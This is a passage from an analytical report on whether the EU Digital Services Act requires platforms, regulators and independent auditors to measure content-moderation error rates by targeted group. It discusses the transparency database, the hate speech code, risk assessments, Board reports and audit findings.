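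Facebook's answer has some merit. If trained reviewers disagree about whether a joke breaks the rules, precision will depend on who does the checking. However, a company can publish how often its reviewers disagree, and removal counts depend on the same ambiguous decisions but don't show the ambiguity. Leaving ambiguous posts out of the measurement would be a particularly bad solution, because it would exclude many reclaimed slurs and quoted insults, which are among the posts that automated systems most often get wrong.

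The template has made part of Davy's criticism out of date. Meta now reports precision and recall for Facebook and Instagram, so ambiguous cases evidently don't make this impossible. Platforms must also describe how much rule-breaking content users see, for instance as a share of all views, which is a form of prevalence. Davy is still right that nobody has defined the metrics and that platforms don't have to report the accuracy of their human moderators. He expects better figures, if any, to come from the largest platforms' risk assessments or from researchers with access to internal data.

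Agarwal and colleagues propose a more modest use for the counts, which is to calculate a minimum error rate. If a platform removes a million posts and later concedes on appeal that 47,000 of the removals were mistakes, at least 4.7% of them were wrong, however few users appealed. A platform that had promised to stay below 3% would have broken its promise. This holds only if the reversals are genuine admissions of error and concern the same removals. The records are large enough for this use. According to Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite, users contested about 165 million decisions in two years through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. But the Act does not require platforms to promise an error rate in advance, so it provides no promised rate to compare with the minimum.

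Such minimums also cannot show which of two groups has the higher error rate. If at least 4.7% of removals were wrong for one group and at least 2% for another, the second group's true rate may still be higher. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot evaluate discrimination and that it protects people less if they appeal less. Their paper is purely theoretical and uses no data from Meta.

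### What the database can show about groups

The eight largest social media platforms sent about 630 million statements of reasons to the Commission's database in the second half of 2025. Each statement describes one decision using a fixed set of 35 attributes, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026). The database must exclude personal data, so it cannot record the speaker's group. It also omits the post, and researchers cannot trace a statement back to one. They therefore cannot judge whether the platform's decision was right, so they cannot measure precision. They cannot measure recall either, because platforms file nothing about posts they leave up.

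Researchers can identify a targeted group only if a category names it. The database now uses the same categories as the reporting template, so a researcher can count actions against incitement to hatred of women but not of Muslims. Even the count for women is hard to interpret, because it may rise when there is more incitement, when the software gets better at finding it, or when the platform mistakenly removes more harmless posts.

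The database cannot supply a breakdown by language either. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, studied 439 million statements from the database's first four months and noted that platforms have no duty to record the language of the content. They also found that 99% of decisions applied throughout the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). The territory field therefore gives almost no indication of where affected users live.

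Adding a field for the targeted group would help only if platforms filled it in carefully. In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) searched 1.58 billion statements for signs that platforms had changed their moderation around the 2024 European elections. They could link one sudden peak, at LinkedIn in September 2024, to the elections because LinkedIn had filed the decisions under a specific category for harm to civic discourse. When TikTok suspended a large number of accounts in May, its stated grounds were too general for them to tell whether the suspensions were related to the elections. Platforms that choose a general category when a specific one is available might well do the same with a field for religion or disability.

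The statements also don't match the platforms' own reports. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, but Trujillo and colleagues found only about 170,000 in the database. X reported 21 million such actions and filed no statements for them. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues could not determine which source was more accurate. The differences may come from counting methods, but until platforms explain them, even simple totals from the database are unreliable evidence.

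The database is more useful for studying how platforms moderate than for studying whom they treat unfairly. It shows how quickly platforms say they act, which rules they cite and how much moderation they automate. A researcher could use this to choose which decisions to request from a platform, and then measure errors by examining the posts themselves.

### The code of conduct on hate speech

Figures by group could also come from a voluntary agreement. In January 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators brought a revised code of conduct on illegal hate speech into the framework of the Act. Its signatories include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They committed to do their best to review at least two thirds of the reports they receive from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours. When the Commission announced the code, it and the board also invited signatories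 to present data for each country, broken down by categories such as race, religion and sexual orientation. Signatories can decline this invitation without breaking a commitment. The invitation concerned data on hate speech in general, so a platform could accept it by publishing the number of posts it removed in each category, without error rates.

The monitoring itself comes closer to measuring under-enforcement. Under the original code, organisations in many member states reported posts they considered illegal hate speech and recorded what the platforms did. In the 2022 round, the platforms removed about 64% of these posts. Platforms may have rightly judged some of the others legal, so the remaining 36% is not a false negative rate. The organisations also chose which posts to report, and the exercise did not cover unreported hate speech. But the organisations did record the ground of hatred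 for each post. If they all selected posts in the same way and an independent lawyer checked a sample, removal rates by ground could show whether platforms remove attacks on Roma less often than attacks on Jews. This would not require any data about the people who wrote the posts.

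## Must platforms assess unequal enforcement as a risk?

Very large platforms must assess whether their moderation discriminates, because Article 34 of the Digital Services Act includes both non-discrimination and content moderation in their yearly risk assessments. No article requires them to compare error rates between groups. There is a good argument that the duty to assess implies such a comparison, but that argument depends on what counts as a diligent assessment and an effective countermeasure.

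### The argument from the text

Under Article 34(1)(b) of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and non-discrimination as defined in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 21 of the Charter bans discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, language, religion, political opinion, disability and sexual orientation. If a platform wrongly removes harmless posts about Muslims more often than harmless posts about Christians, it affects both rights. Attacks on a group that a platform fails to remove can also fall under Article 34(1)(a), which covers the spread of illegal content.

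*Platform Practice and Non-Discrimination* (Rachinger, 2025) traces the Act's several terms for unequal treatment to Article 21 of the Charter, which covers indirect as well as direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group without good justification. A hate speech classifier that applies the same threshold to every post is a neutral rule in this sense. A platform therefore cannot complete its assessment by showing that nobody intended harm. BSR found that Meta's moderation had affected Arabic speakers unequally, even though it found no such intention at the company.

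Article 34(2) requires platforms to consider "whether and how" their moderation systems and the enforcement of their terms influence each risk. Their assessment of discrimination must therefore cover their own moderation as well as what users do to one another. They must also take regional and linguistic differences into account.

Article 35 then requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they have found. Its list of possible measures includes changing moderation processes and testing algorithmic systems.

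The duty of diligent and objective enforcement in Article 14(4) also binds smaller services. The clearest statement about discrimination is in recital 47, under which providers should enforce their restrictions in a "non-arbitrary and non-discriminatory manner". Recitals explain an EU law and guide its interpretation, but they cannot create duties by themselves. Rachinger counts eight references in the Act to discriminatory content or behaviour, seven of them in recitals. The other is in Article 20(4), which covers how platforms handle complaints.

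### Why measurement might follow

The word "effective" in Article 35 is the best reason to think that platforms must measure errors by group. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 7% of harmless posts about group A and 3% of harmless posts about group B, with equal numbers of harmless posts about each. It retrains its classifier to fix the problem, and the overall false positive rate falls from 5% to 4%. But the rate for group A may still be 7%, while the rate for group B has fallen to 1%. Retraining would then have widened the gap, and the platform could not know this without measuring the rate for each group.

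The definition of indirect discrimination also supports comparing groups, because a disadvantage exists only relative to someone else. A platform therefore has to compare groups in some way before it can say that its moderation treats them equally.

The legislators also expected platforms to have test results. Article 34(3) requires platforms to keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. According to recital 85, the documents should include the underlying data and "data on the testing of their algorithmic systems". Under Article 40(3), regulators can ask a platform to explain how it tested those systems.

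### Why it might not

None of these provisions specifies a metric, whereas the rules on transparency reports require error rates. The list of measures in Article 35 begins with "may include, where applicable", so testing is one option among several.

Recital 90 strengthens this objection. Under it, platforms should test their assumptions with the groups most affected, for example through surveys, focus groups and round tables. A company that had invited Muslim and disability organisations to a round table could say it had followed the recital. However, the participants can describe only the removals they know about, and cannot tell how often the platform removes similar posts about other groups. The recital also calls for assessments based on "the best available information and scientific insights", and since 2018 researchers have published methods for comparing a classifier's errors between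 groups.

Rachinger doubts that the Act requires platforms to measure bias. Articles 14 and 16 contain no duty to set up a process for detecting bias, so they offer little protection against bias that nobody has noticed. Article 34 goes further, but it prescribes no method, and its success depends on whom the platforms choose to carry out the assessment. Rachinger recommends regular audits of moderation systems, beyond what the law requires. Regulators must also weigh the cost of finding and correcting bias against platforms' right to conduct a business. This consideration is serious for a small forum under Article 14, but much less persuasive for companies the size of Meta or Google, which already calculate error rates for their transparency reports.

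Platforms might also object that a wrongful removal is an individual mistake and not a systemic risk, but a false positive rate describes how a system treats thousands of posts. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which the national coordinators work together, says in its second yearly report that risks to free expression concern systems rather than individual pieces of content. This supports measuring the rate, because a regulator can learn little about a system from a single removal.

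The Board also distinguishes between a risk of harm and harm that has occurred. Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, so a platform that lists ways its software might discriminate, without checking whether it has, has completed only part of the assessment. A platform could still use the Board's distinction to argue that it need only describe the possibilities.

The Act seems to require very large platforms to find out whether their moderation errors fall unequally on different groups, but to let them choose the method. The case for measurement becomes much stronger once a platform has identified a particular inequality. In its 2025 risk assessment for Facebook, which the Board quotes, Meta names "language/dialect limitations of human reviewers or classifiers" as one way its moderation can harm free expression. Meta's system for sending Arabic posts to reviewers who understand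 the dialect is a sensible response, but Meta would need error rates by dialect from before and after it introduced the system to show that it works. If Meta has these figures, the Commission could ask for them under Article 40.

### Which groups to compare

A platform that wanted to measure unequal enforcement would have to decide which groups to compare. The Charter's list of prohibited grounds for discrimination is long and not exhaustive, and it includes political opinion. Complaints that platforms treat conservatives unfairly therefore fall under the same article as complaints from transgender or Black users.

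Unequal enforcement is harder to detect when it depends on a combination of grounds, such as sex and religion. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 9% of harmless posts by Muslim women and by Christian men, but only 1% of those by Muslim men and by Christian women. If the four groups post equally often, the rate is 5% for women, men, Muslims and Christians alike. The woman who quoted the insult from the tram would be in one of the two groups with a 9% rate, but comparing rates by sex or by religion alone would not reveal the disparity.

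Rachinger argues that risk assessments must cover such combinations. The EU's Court of Justice has been reluctant to recognise them, and held in 2016 that combining several grounds creates "no new category of discrimination". That case was not about platforms, and Rachinger thinks EU law allows a broader interpretation. Still, a platform that checked each ground separately would have a reasonable legal defence.

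### What platforms put in their assessments

Platforms mostly rate risks instead of measuring errors. They estimate how severe and probable each risk is before any countermeasures, and then how much of it remains afterwards. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compares how social media companies did this in their 2024 assessments.

| Company | Criteria for severity | Levels of severity |
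|---|---|---|
| Google | Scope, how hard the harm is to repair | No scale |
| Meta | Scope, nature of the impact, affected demographic | 5 |
| TikTok | Scope, scale, nature of the impact, affected demographic | 5 |
| X | Scope, scale, how hard the harm is to repair | 5 |

Ratings of this kind can understate harm to small minorities. TikTok defines scope as the number of people affected in the EU. If its software wrongly removed one in five harmless posts in Romani, the problem would rate low on scope because few users write in Romani, even if it made the platform almost useless to them. Meta and TikTok could correct this by using their affected-demographic criterion to give extra weight to minorities, but they might use it mainly for children instead.

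Article 34 of the Digital Services Act treats fundamental rights as one of four areas of systemic risk, next to illegal content, elections and public security, and harms such as gender-based violence. The Oversight Board's *Freedom of Expression Centerpiece of Systemic Risk Assessments* (2025) criticises the Act for leaving "systemic risks" undefined, and notes that the term has no basis in global human rights law. Under human rights law, a person whose speech is restricted can ask whether the restriction was justified, however few others it affected. A risk manager instead weighs how large and how likely the harm is, and may tolerate a small one. Article 35 limits this trade-off by requiring platforms to consider how their countermeasures affect fundamental rights. A platform that lowers its threshold to catch more hate speech should therefore consider whose harmless posts it will also remove.

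The ratings give little information about groups. In 2024 Meta rated hate speech on Facebook at tier 4 before countermeasures and tier 2 after them, with the same result for Instagram. Pinterest rated the spread of illegal content as a medium risk before its controls and a low risk after them. None of these ratings distinguishes attacks on Jews from attacks on disabled people. They are also hard to check against other evidence. Facebook's reported recall of 52% does not contradict its rating, because it covers a later period and every kind of violation, but a reader cannot tell what recall would have justified tier 3.

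The Board's second report quotes what several companies wrote about discrimination, hate speech and free expression in their assessments.

- Meta, for Facebook, mentions over-enforcement against posts that break no rule, failure to remove posts that do, and the limitations with dialects.
- Microsoft, for its search engine Bing, describes discrimination as a risk from "content or activities" on the service.
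- X attributes the risk of hate speech to features such as anonymous profiles and direct messages, and to outside events.
- Booking.com discusses whether people with disabilities or limited digital skills can use its site.

None of the quoted passages contains an error rate, for any group or overall, but they are short extracts and the full assessments may include such figures. The passages show that companies understand discrimination on their services in very different ways, and only Meta's clearly includes the company's own mistakes. X had gone further in the opposite direction in 2024, explaining that "bad actors can misuse the service". Watolla, who quotes this explanation, objects that it shifts responsibility away from the platform. It also makes unequal enforcement easy to overlook, because a classifier can misread a reclaimed slur without any bad actor being involved.

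The risk assessments may not be improving much from year to year. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society organisations Liberties and EPD, compared the first two rounds and found no substantive change in how platforms dealt with risks to civic discourse and elections. It did not examine discrimination, where progress could have been faster or slower.

### What the Board made of them

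Article 35(2) requires the Board to publish a yearly report on the most prominent systemic risks and best practices for mitigating them. The first report appeared on 18 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Board for Digital Services and European Commission released First report* (2025), it covered the year to 16 February 2025 and drew on risk assessments, audits and civil society submissions.

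The Board warned that over-moderation could harm civic discourse and free expression. It also concluded that AI in content moderation "may both represent a risk factor and a mitigation measure". Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, interprets the emphasis on free speech as a reply to US government accusations that the Act amounts to censorship. If this is right, the Board had a political reason to discuss over-moderation as a threat to everyone's speech, and less reason to ask whose speech it affects most.

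Watolla mainly criticises the Board for listing countermeasures without evaluating whether they work. The Board also failed to show how risks vary between member states, although the Act requires a breakdown by country. Both criticisms are fair, but Watolla is mistaken in claiming that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised. In the sentence Watolla quotes as support, the Board wrote the opposite, that its report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", and it repeated the sentence in 2026. This restriction is significant for unequal enforcement because a measured difference in error rates is a harm that has already occurred. The Board's reports describe the possibility of such differences but omit evidence of their size.

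The second report, published on 1 July 2026, covers 23 very large platforms and two search engines. It discusses moderation errors mainly in relation to free expression. Companies and civil society organisations told the Board that automated systems may misread context, nuance or cultural references and produce "false positives". Companies added that human moderators make mistakes and may have cultural or political biases. Both groups pointed out that weak moderation can silence people, for example when harassment drives women out of public debate.

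The section on non-discrimination deals mostly with what users post, such as racist narratives and coded insults, and with barriers for disabled people. Its one paragraph on moderation systems relies only on reports from civil society organisations. They complained of under-enforcement, saying that automated moderation often fails to detect coded speech, sarcasm and text in images in some languages, including those of diasporas in the EU. This matters all the more because platforms need not publish accuracy figures for some languages, including Arabic, Turkish and Kurdish.

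As a result, the Board says little about over-enforcement against particular groups in either its section on over-enforcement or its section on discrimination. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial classifiers wrongly flag harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. This pattern is relevant to both subjects, but neither section covers it.

The Board comes closest to discussing group-level measurement in its chapter on countermeasures. Some companies said they monitor performance and test their models, partly to reduce bias in enforcement. The Board does not explain what bias they tested for or what they found. Some civil society organisations suggested checking moderation decisions against "gold standard labelled data", meaning posts that experts have carefully judged in advance. If those posts were also labelled by targeted group, the same test would give error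 rates for each group with little extra work.

For the second year, the Board declined to call any measure a best practice, or even a good one, explaining that the Act is still at an early stage. It warned that companies may adopt a measure because it is cheap, and that mentioning a measure does not prove they use it properly. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves platforms without the Board's guidance on whether to address unequal enforcement by running a round table or calculating error rates.

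The Commission could settle the matter faster by issuing guidelines. Article 35(3) allows it to do so for specific risks after a public consultation, as it has already done for elections. Guidelines on discriminatory moderation could recommend a common set of groups and metrics. They would not be binding, but a platform that ignored them would have to explain how else it had checked whether its moderation was fair.

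### Commission cases and court rulings

Several of the Commission's cases concern moderation, though not primarily unequal treatment of the groups discussed so far. In December 2023 it opened proceedings against X, partly over how the company assessed and countered the spread of illegal content. It later fined X €120 million, but for other breaches, including obstacles to researchers' access to data.

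In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Meta that come closer to unequal enforcement. It suspected that Meta had broken the Act by showing political content to fewer people on Facebook and Instagram. Political opinion is a protected ground in the Charter, but reducing the reach of all political posts does not by itself favour one opinion over another. The Commission based this part of the case on transparency, users' means of redress and risks to civic discourse and elections.

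In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence when they appealed. Such a restriction could affect some groups more than others. A gay man who used a reclaimed slur in a greeting needs to explain the context, whereas someone who posted a banned advertisement usually has little to explain.

The Commission's preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements may matter more for the legal argument. If the Commission confirms its objection to the quality of Meta's risk assessment, platforms will know they can breach Article 34 by assessing a risk badly. The Commission would still have to decide what a good assessment of discrimination contains.

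Courts have addressed the subject in cases brought by individual users. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in favour of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, after X made his account harder to find without properly telling him why. The court did not need to know how often X made the same mistake with other people.

In *Egenberger* (2018), an employment case, the Court of Justice confirmed that the ban on discrimination in Article 21 of the Charter can apply between private parties. Article 54 of the Digital Services Act provides for compensation when a platform's breach of the Act causes damage. If national courts allow discrimination claims against very large platforms, a user will normally have to show that the platform treats comparable posts about other groups more leniently, and the platform holds the records needed for that comparison.

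## What must independent auditors check, and what have they checked?

Independent auditors must check whether very large platforms comply with the Digital Services Act, but no rule clearly requires the auditors to calculate moderation error rates by group. None of the main studies of the published audits describes an auditor doing so. Auditors would be well placed to try, because platforms must give them access to internal records and testing environments.

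### How the yearly audit works

Article 37 of the Act requires a very large platform to pay an independent organisation to audit it at least once a year. The audit covers any commitments the platform has made under codes of conduct and all the due diligence duties in the Act, including the duty in Article 14(4) to enforce terms diligently and objectively.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the audit regulation for short, contains the detailed rules. The auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each obligation:

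- "positive" if the platform complied;
- "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements;
- "negative" if it did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. After any opinion that is not fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will respond. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*).

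Auditors must reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of certainty. This means being confident that the platform complied, whereas limited assurance, a weaker standard, would only require an auditor to report that it had found no sign of a material error. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance may withhold a conclusion but has to explain why.

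Each auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the point at which mistakes become serious enough to change the conclusion. A platform-wide threshold can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose an auditor tolerates 5% wrong moderation decisions, and posts about Roma account for 1% of all decisions. The platform could get every decision about those posts wrong and still pass, as long as it got about 96% of the others right. The regulation also allows qualitative thresholds, so an auditor could treat a large gap between groups as material regardless of the groups' size.

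### Whose benchmarks?

Before the audit begins, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor must then define the audit criteria "on the basis of" this information. Zornetta quotes a critic who compared the benchmarks to an answer key that platforms write for their own homework. If a platform's only benchmark for fair enforcement is an overall error rate, for example, an auditor could check that rate and nothing else.

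Holznagel argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that auditors have misread this rule. Under Article 37 they must assess compliance with the Act, so they have to work out for themselves what it requires. The platform's benchmarks can be used to measure compliance but not to define it. This argument is persuasive because the Act ranks above the Commission's regulation. However, recital 16 of the regulation supports the opposite reading. Under that recital, an auditor who finds that a platform meets its own benchmarks, but has reservations about them, should conclude "positive with comments", so a platform with a poor benchmark would still pass.

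In practice, the platform's interpretation has prevailed. The accounting firm EY agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no passage in EY's audit of Facebook that interprets the Act independently or calls one of Meta's definitions inadequate. The reports do reveal some of these definitions. For example, Facebook treats a decision on a user's complaint as timely if it takes no more than 72 hours. If a platform had a benchmark for unequal errors, the audit report would be a natural place to publish it.

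### What the rules say about groups

Article 12 of the audit regulation comes closest to requiring figures by group. If an auditor relies on a sample, the sample must be representative and must, "as appropriate", reflect concerns about particular groups, "such as minors or vulnerable groups and minorities". This could matter because a random sample of 1,000 moderation decisions would include only about ten involving a group that features in 1% of decisions, too few to estimate an error rate. An auditor who wanted to analyse that group would have to sample additional posts about it.

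But the auditor decides what is appropriate, and Article 12 applies only to auditors who take a sample. The "appropriate analysis" it requires of a group's concerns need not include an error rate. The auditor must justify the sampling method in the report, so readers can at least see whether the auditor considered minorities.

Article 13 covers audits of the yearly risk assessment. The auditor must examine "whether and how" the platform tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. A round table could be enough for this too, so the auditor would not have to ask for error rates. The auditor must also examine how the platform accounted for regional and linguistic differences and whether it relied on scientific insights.

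Article 14 may be more useful, although it does not mention particular groups. It requires the auditor to assess whether countermeasures are effective, partly by comparing how the platform addressed a risk before and after introducing them. For Meta's routing of Arabic posts by dialect, the obvious comparison is between error rates before and after the change. A description of the old and new procedures could hardly show that the change was effective, although an auditor could argue that it meets the requirement, because the text refers to how the platform addressed the risk and not to how large the risk was.

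### When auditors have to run tests

In the regulation, a test is a measurement, experiment or other check, such as running labelled posts through a classifier. Article 10(5) always requires auditors to test the platform's internal controls, meaning the procedures it uses to monitor its own compliance. They must also analyse information about whether the platform complies, including information about algorithmic systems, but they have to test compliance directly only if they have "reasonable doubts" or consider a test necessary.

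The rule on internal controls favours platforms that check their own classifiers less. An auditor has to test any regular check for bias that a company runs on its classifier, but has no such check to test if the company doesn't run one. A careful auditor would still count that gap against the company's risk assessment.

Reasonable doubts can come from sources outside the platform, and Article 10(4) names reports by the European Board for Digital Services as one. The Board's 2026 report includes complaints about under-enforcement, so an auditor would find it hard to justify having no doubts about how a platform assessed that risk. The report gives weaker grounds for a test of over-enforcement against particular groups. But the list of outside sources is open-ended, and research such as Hartmann and colleagues' tests of commercial classifiers could arguably justify such a test.

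Recital 30, which is not binding, gives examples of what a test might involve. One is to "independently reproduce and assess results of accuracy indicators". For a hate speech classifier, the auditor would draw a sample of posts, ask trained reviewers to judge them again and recalculate precision and recall. If the reviewers also recorded which group each post targets, the auditor could calculate both figures for each group, though small groups would require a larger sample.

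Auditors must also check that a platform's published figures contain no material error or omission that would make them misleading. This should affect Snapchat, whose figures for late 2025 appear to contradict one another. An auditor would find it harder to call an overall error rate misleading for hiding differences between groups, because the Commission's reporting template makes demographic comparisons optional.

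An auditor who never calculates error rates by group therefore breaks no clear rule. The best argument that an auditor must calculate them in a particular case rests on the requirement for reasonable assurance, which means a high level of confidence. If a platform says it has reduced an inequality in its moderation, and credible outside evidence casts doubt on this, an auditor cannot be highly confident that the countermeasure works unless someone has measured the inequality.

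### The first round

In late 2024, 19 services published their first audit reports. EY audited ten of them, Deloitte four and KPMG three. (Zornetta gives EY's total as nine but lists ten clients.) X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist. The table shows the number of obligations in each of Zornetta's categories for the eight social media services. Its last column combines obligations that auditors skipped because of a Commission investigation with those for which they lacked evidence.

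| Service | Auditor | Complied | Partly complied | Did not comply | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | EY | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| Instagram | EY | 50 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte | 46 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Pinterest | EY | 61 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Snapchat | EY | 64 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| TikTok | KPMG | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| X | FTI | 72 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| YouTube | EY | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

These counts vary widely by source. Across all 19 services, about 3% of the verdicts in Zornetta's table are failures. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, a KPMG article in Compact, reports that 11% of conclusions in the same round were negative, with at least one in every report except Wikipedia's. The "partly complied" verdicts in Zornetta's table probably include findings that KPMG counted as negative.

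Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of its auditor's conclusions showed full compliance. This matches the table only if we exclude the 14 obligations without a verdict. Including them lowers the share to 71% for Facebook and 74% for Instagram.

For Facebook, the 14 obligations include most of those that matter for unequal enforcement. EY reached no conclusion on how the company identifies and reduces systemic risks, on its statements of reasons or on the main rules for appeals. EY explained that the Commission was investigating these matters and might hold evidence EY had not seen. KPMG likewise skipped TikTok's risk assessment. Both firms belong to the European Contact Group, an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases.

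Holznagel calls these gaps illegitimate, because nothing in Article 37 exempts obligations under investigation from audit and EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully. The audit regulation allows an auditor to withhold a conclusion for lack of assurance. But if an auditor can do so merely because unseen evidence might exist, an investigation into discriminatory moderation would stop auditors from assessing it, possibly for years.

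### What the auditors examined

Auditors looked at individual cases. Zornetta found that they relied more on checking samples and outcomes than on evaluating a platform's systems of control, although most of the evidence came from the platforms. Holznagel found that auditors tested cautiously and described their tests in abstract terms. In one example, EY submitted or inspected a report through Facebook's reporting form and confirmed that an acknowledgement arrived.

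A check of this kind can confirm that the platform followed a procedure, but not whether its decision was right. Suppose an auditor's sample contained the post by the woman insulted on the tram. The auditor could verify that the platform promptly sent her a statement of reasons, named the hate speech rule and disclosed its use of automation. The removal of her post would pass each of these checks, even though she had attacked nobody. To find the mistake, the auditor would have to read the post and apply the rule to it.

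Neither Holznagel nor Zornetta describes an auditor who re-judged a sample of moderation decisions in this way or compared errors between groups. Holznagel read most but not all of the reports, and Zornetta concentrated on transparency duties, so they may have missed an isolated attempt, but the practice was probably not common.

The auditors' most relevant check for unequal enforcement between groups was whether platforms had published accuracy figures by language. Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube had not done so properly. Amazon had broken its figures down by store instead, and Booking.com had left out five official languages. FTI faulted X for publishing no error rates for its automated systems. These findings are useful, but they don't show whether the published figures were right.

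A few auditors tested published numbers. Deloitte applied the online shop Zalando's own methods to the company's internal data and got different results from the published ones. This kind of recalculation is close to what recital 30 recommends, but it only reproduces counts and cannot show whether a moderation decision was correct. At LinkedIn, Deloitte could not verify the moderation report because the company had no documented list of the systems and steps used to produce it.

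An auditor who accepts a platform's definition of accuracy has no reason to object to a correctly calculated figure, even if it measures accuracy poorly. KPMG found TikTok compliant with its duty to report accuracy, although TikTok's definition for late 2023 counted uncontested mistakes as accurate decisions.

The auditors also limited their responsibility for software. In its report on YouTube, EY warned that algorithms may "introduce biases of the human programmer resulting in repeated errors", but declined to give an opinion or assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of YouTube's algorithmic systems. Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's of LinkedIn. Audit firms routinely use disclaimers to limit their liability, so this wording alone does not prove that they ignored the algorithms. But the disclaimers exclude the algorithms, which an audit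 for unequal enforcement needs to examine. A classifier that repeatedly mistakes harmless posts about Muslims for hate speech, for example, makes the kind of repeated error EY warned about.

Audits of other algorithmic duties had similar weaknesses. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on recommendations, advertising and the protection of minors, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* examined how auditors checked a single advertising rule on eight platforms. All eight passed, although the auditors seemed to understand the rule differently and were not equally rigorous. If auditors disagree about what counts as disclosing an advertisement, their conclusions about discriminatory moderation are unlikely to be comparable without further guidance.

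### X changes its auditor

FTI's audit of X was the most critical of the first round. FTI Consulting (2024) carried it out from 17 March to 26 August 2024 and included the obligations that the Commission was investigating. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that FTI was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. One reason was that X had not properly analysed how its content moderation influenced those risks. FTI also criticised X for treating its policy of showing borderline posts to fewer people, instead of removing them, purely as a way to reduce risk. Such a policy can also create risks, for instance when it leaves veiled attacks on a minority online.

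X refused to implement these recommendations, citing the open investigation and legal uncertainty. For the second round it replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO (2025) audited X to the standard of reasonable assurance but, as Albert reports, gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. These included X's risk assessment, on which FTI's conclusion had been unfavourable.

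FTI's audit had weaknesses too. It found that X had complied with its duty to submit statements of reasons to the public database. Zornetta points out that X had reported 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms, but the database contained no statement in which X disclosed using automation. An auditor could have noticed this discrepancy by comparing the two public sources.

### The second and third rounds

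The second round covered 23 services, and 21 of them published their reports in late November and early December 2025. According to Compact, 19 received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one. One failed obligation is enough for a negative overall opinion, so most services received one even though 79% of the individual conclusions were positive, 15% were positive with comments and only 6% were negative. KPMG found that platforms failed most often on Article 16(5), which requires them to tell people who report a post what they decided and how to challenge it. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on this in 43% of the reports.

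The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% may be due to better compliance, new auditors, more obligations without a verdict, or the four services that joined the audits that year. The percentages don't show whether platforms made fewer moderation mistakes.

For the first time, audits of five signatories (Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube) covered the code of conduct on hate speech. Auditors of a code must measure the performance indicators its signatories have agreed on and check whether the reported data are accurate. This code's indicators measure how quickly platforms review reports of hate speech. If signatories added an indicator for removals by ground of hatred, auditors would have to verify separate figures for attacks on Roma, Jews or disabled people. This would be a fairly easy way to get data on groups into the audits, but the platforms would have to agree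 to it.

The third round is still appearing. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) noted on 1 December 2026 that some services had yet to publish, and found that child safety dominates the new documents. FTI, which audits Pornhub, rejected the site's arguments against checking the age of all visitors and found it non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. This shows that an auditor can reject a platform's reasoning on a contested question. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors helped, because most companies now compare their own procedures with them, but no such guidelines exist on discriminatory moderation.

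These audits are also the first to cover a period in which platforms had to publish precision and recall in the Commission's new format. Whether the auditors tested those figures will be a good sign of how seriously they take recital 30. Scott and Jahangir helped build a searchable library of the risk assessments and audits, which makes passages on minorities or false positives much quicker to find. It finds only exact words, so a search with no results doesn't prove that an auditor ignored the subject.

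### Independence

The Act bars auditors from charging a fee that depends on the result. They must not have sold the platform other relevant services in the previous 12 months, and they may audit the same platform for no more than ten years in a row. The platform still decides whether to hire the auditor again, which is the main conflict of interest. FTI's fee did not depend on its verdict on X, but FTI lost X as a client after giving a negative verdict.

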